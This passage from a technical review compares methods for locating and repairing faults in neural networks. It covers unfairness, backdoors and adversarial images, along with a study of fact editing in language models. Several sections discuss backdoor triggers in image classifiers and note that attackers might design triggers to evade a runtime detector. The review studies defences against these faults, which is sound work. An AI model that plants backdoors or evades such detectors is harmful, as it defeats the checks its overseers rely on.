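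The paper measures its main gains with a score that adds the percentage reduction in failures to the percentage change in accuracy. For unfairness, SHARPEN averaged 76.21 and IDNN 64.39, a lead of 11.82. Most of the lead comes from SHARPEN removing more unfairness (78.05% against 68.36%), and the rest from its losing less accuracy (1.84% against 3.97%). The score gives equal weight to a 1% reduction in unfairness and 1% of accuracy, which a bank or a hospital might not accept.

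SHARPEN did not beat IDNN on every task. For gender in the income data, IDNN reduced unfairness by 72% and SHARPEN by 57%. Sun and colleagues call IDNN marginally better there, but its lead in the combined score was 10.83, nearly as large as SHARPEN's average lead across all five tasks.

### Repairing the wrong neurons on purpose

SHARPEN's search for weights might succeed whichever neurons it starts from, so Sun and colleagues tested it on random neurons and on those their method ranked lowest. The table shows percentage changes in failures, with changes in accuracy in brackets.

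| Task | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | −0.5 (−1.5) | −0.1 (−0.1) | −99.1 (−0.6) |
| Adversarial images, VGG13 | −0.5 (−0.7) | −0.7 (−0.1) | −95.0 (−0.7) |
| Unfairness by race, income data | −36.4 (−1.5) | −16.7 (−3.1) | −90.8 (−2.4) |

The choice of neurons clearly matters for the backdoor and the adversarial images. But changing random neurons reduced unfairness 40% as much as changing the highest-ranked ones did.

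Weng and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. Their method, AtPatch, edits the *attention map*, a table in which each column shows how much all tokens draw on one particular token. A detector trained on examples with and without the failure identifies abnormal columns while the network runs. AtPatch replaces these with average columns from normal inputs and rescales the others. It reduced the average success rate of the backdoor attacks from 98.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

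When Weng and colleagues replaced one to three random columns, a backdoor in the digit network still succeeded in 89.3% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they replaced the columns the detector had chosen. But in the income data, replacing random columns lowered unfairness by age from 19.0% to 9.6%, about as low as IDNN got with neurons it had selected.

Unfairness may be easier than a backdoor to reduce by accident, because a network can become fairer by responding less to all of its inputs. Suppose three-quarters of the people in a data set have low incomes. A network that predicts a low income for everybody is 75% accurate, and changing a person's race or age never changes its prediction. Damaging random parts of a network may push it toward giving everybody the same prediction. A backdoor is a specific response to a specific trigger, so random damage is unlikely to remove it without also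 ruining the network. Reports of fairness repairs should therefore include the result for random units, as these two teams did.

SHARPEN's localisation first selects layers and then neurons within them, but Sun and colleagues do not say whether the random neurons came from the same layers. If they came from the whole network, the advantage over random selection might be due mainly to choosing the right layers. Repairing 20 random neurons from the selected layers would settle this.

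The evidence for the other two methods is less direct. Chen and colleagues report that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons INNER had found, which suggests that the selection has some value of its own. Openja and colleagues found that FairFLRep works best when both the localisation and the repair take fairness into account. That supports their design but doesn't show whether random weights would have done as well.

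### Checking against neurons known to be faulty

Repair results are only indirect evidence about localisation. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 1,654 image classifiers with backdoors in neurons they had chosen beforehand, so localisation can be checked directly. The classifiers cover four kinds of attack, four network designs and three data sets, and they vary in the number of faulty neurons.

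Six methods for locating the neurons, four of them designed specifically for backdoors, did badly. They averaged 17.64% on a score for agreement with the true set, where 100% is a perfect match. Deleting the neurons they identified lowered the attack's success by an average of 39.54%, and retraining only those neurons lowered it by 41.45%.

These figures suggest that the near-total repairs elsewhere are weaker evidence of accurate localisation. A method can weaken a backdoor by changing neurons that pass on the trigger's signal, even if the attacker never altered them. Changing neurons the attacker did alter may also fail to weaken the backdoor, because it can survive the loss of some of its neurons.

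Xiao and colleagues assume that a small part of a network is responsible for a backdoor, which is true of their networks because of how they were built. Backdoors that an attacker creates by adding examples to the training data may be more spread out, and ordinary faults may be even more so. SHARPEN appeared after this collection, so it would be useful to run it on these networks next.

### Does knowing the location help with editing?

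All these methods are based on the assumption that an error is best corrected where it arises. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested a similar assumption for facts that language models have learned.

The researchers located each fact with a form of activation patching. They disturbed the words naming the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activations of one layer at a time to see where the answer came back. They then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. Editing did not work best in the layers where restoring the activations had worked best. For one variant of the editing task, success at restoring and success at editing were related, but the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the localisation did.

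Restoring activations shows which layer carries enough information to produce the answer, while editing shows which weights can override that answer. A later layer can override an answer even if it plays no part in storing the answer. In the mail filter, patching would identify neuron A, but changing the threshold also changes the verdict.

A defender of localisation could argue that overriding an answer is too easy a test. Raising the threshold corrects the invoice message but also lets spam through, which correcting the faulty weights would not do. Any advantage of editing the correct location should show up more in the side effects and in how well the repair carries over to new inputs than in whether the edit fixes the original case.

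SHARPEN's results for backdoors show that localisation can matter a great deal, since random neurons were useless there. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' results. An attacker adds a backdoor by training the network briefly on one trigger, which may leave a compact trace, while a language model learns a fact from many texts over a long training run. The methods also differ, since SHARPEN looks for units that behave differently when the network fails, while Hase and colleagues looked for layers that restore a correct answer. Neither result is much evidence about an ordinary error such as the goat in the meadow, for which nobody seems to have compared located neurons with random ones.

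It is safest to treat the location as a first guess. If freezing or adjusting the located neurons doesn't work, an engineer can next try changing the layers before and after them, and run the same tests for side effects.

### Retraining on examples built from the pattern

An engineer can also use a pattern in the input to guide a repair, without having to decide which neurons to change. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts without changing the model, but an engineer who can retrain the model can use the same patterns to choose new training examples. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) similarly choose examples for retraining, based on differences in a network's internal state.

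For the goat classifier, the engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs of goats on grass, from as many different meadows as possible.
2. Set some of the meadows aside for testing before any training takes place.
3. Add photographs of sheep on grass as well, so that the network doesn't learn that grass means "goat".
4. Train the network further on the new photographs mixed with old ones.
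5. Train a second copy for just as long on the same number of ordinary photographs. If it improves equally, the pattern contributed nothing.

Removing training examples is riskier than adding them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* that the examples behind a failure may also contain useful information, so erasing their influence can harm the model. If the mail filter's engineer deleted every spam message containing "urgent" and "invoice" from the training data, the filter would stop blocking the legitimate invoice, but it would also lose what it had learned about invoice fraud.

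Adding artificial examples can lower accuracy too. ADF, an older method, generates cases in which a network treats people differently because of a protected attribute, then retrains the network on them. In Weng and colleagues' tests, ADF lowered unfairness from 9.9% to 2.8%, about as far as IDNN did, but accuracy fell from 79.2% to 73.9%. Real photographs of goats in meadows should do less harm than generated records because they are the kind of input the network will receive in use.

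### When the failure returns in another form

A repaired network may classify the original input correctly and still have the fault. Suppose retraining lowers the toy filter's weight for "invoice" from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves "urgent" at 0.6. The invoice message now scores 0.9 and gets through, and so does every other honest message with those two words. But if "refund" has a weight of 0.5, an honest message with "urgent" and "refund" scores 1.1 and is still marked as spam.

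Testing only the original pair would miss this. The engineer should instead collect the honest messages that the repaired filter still blocks, run the search on each, and compare the patterns with those from before the repair. If "urgent" keeps appearing in different combinations, its own weight is probably too high.

A similar comparison for the goat classifier might give the following numbers of errors. The figures are invented.

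| New photographs | Before | After training on the pattern | After training on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 goats on grass | 30 | 4 | 27 |
| 200 goats on rocks | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 200 sheep on grass | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 40 goats in front of green walls | 24 | 21 | 23 |

The first row looks like a success, and the last column shows that extra training alone doesn't account for it. But the third row shows that the network now mistakes 9% of sheep on grass for goats, up from 1%. Training on more photographs of sheep in meadows might fix that. The last row suggests that the explanation was too narrow. The network seems to respond to green backgrounds in general, and retraining taught it an exception for grass.

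Published comparisons rarely cover faults other than those the repair targeted. Weng and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, tested their repaired networks on new inputs, but with the same attacks and protected attributes that the repairs targeted. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a new trigger would need a new detector, and that an attacker might design triggers to evade the existing one. AtPatch also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the attack works again whenever someone runs the network without the detector.

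Chen and colleagues add that earlier repair methods have left networks with uneven accuracy across classes, or made small changes to the input more likely to cause errors. An engineer should therefore compare the accuracy for each class before and after a repair. With ten equally common classes, accuracy on one can fall by 20 percentage points while overall accuracy falls by only two.
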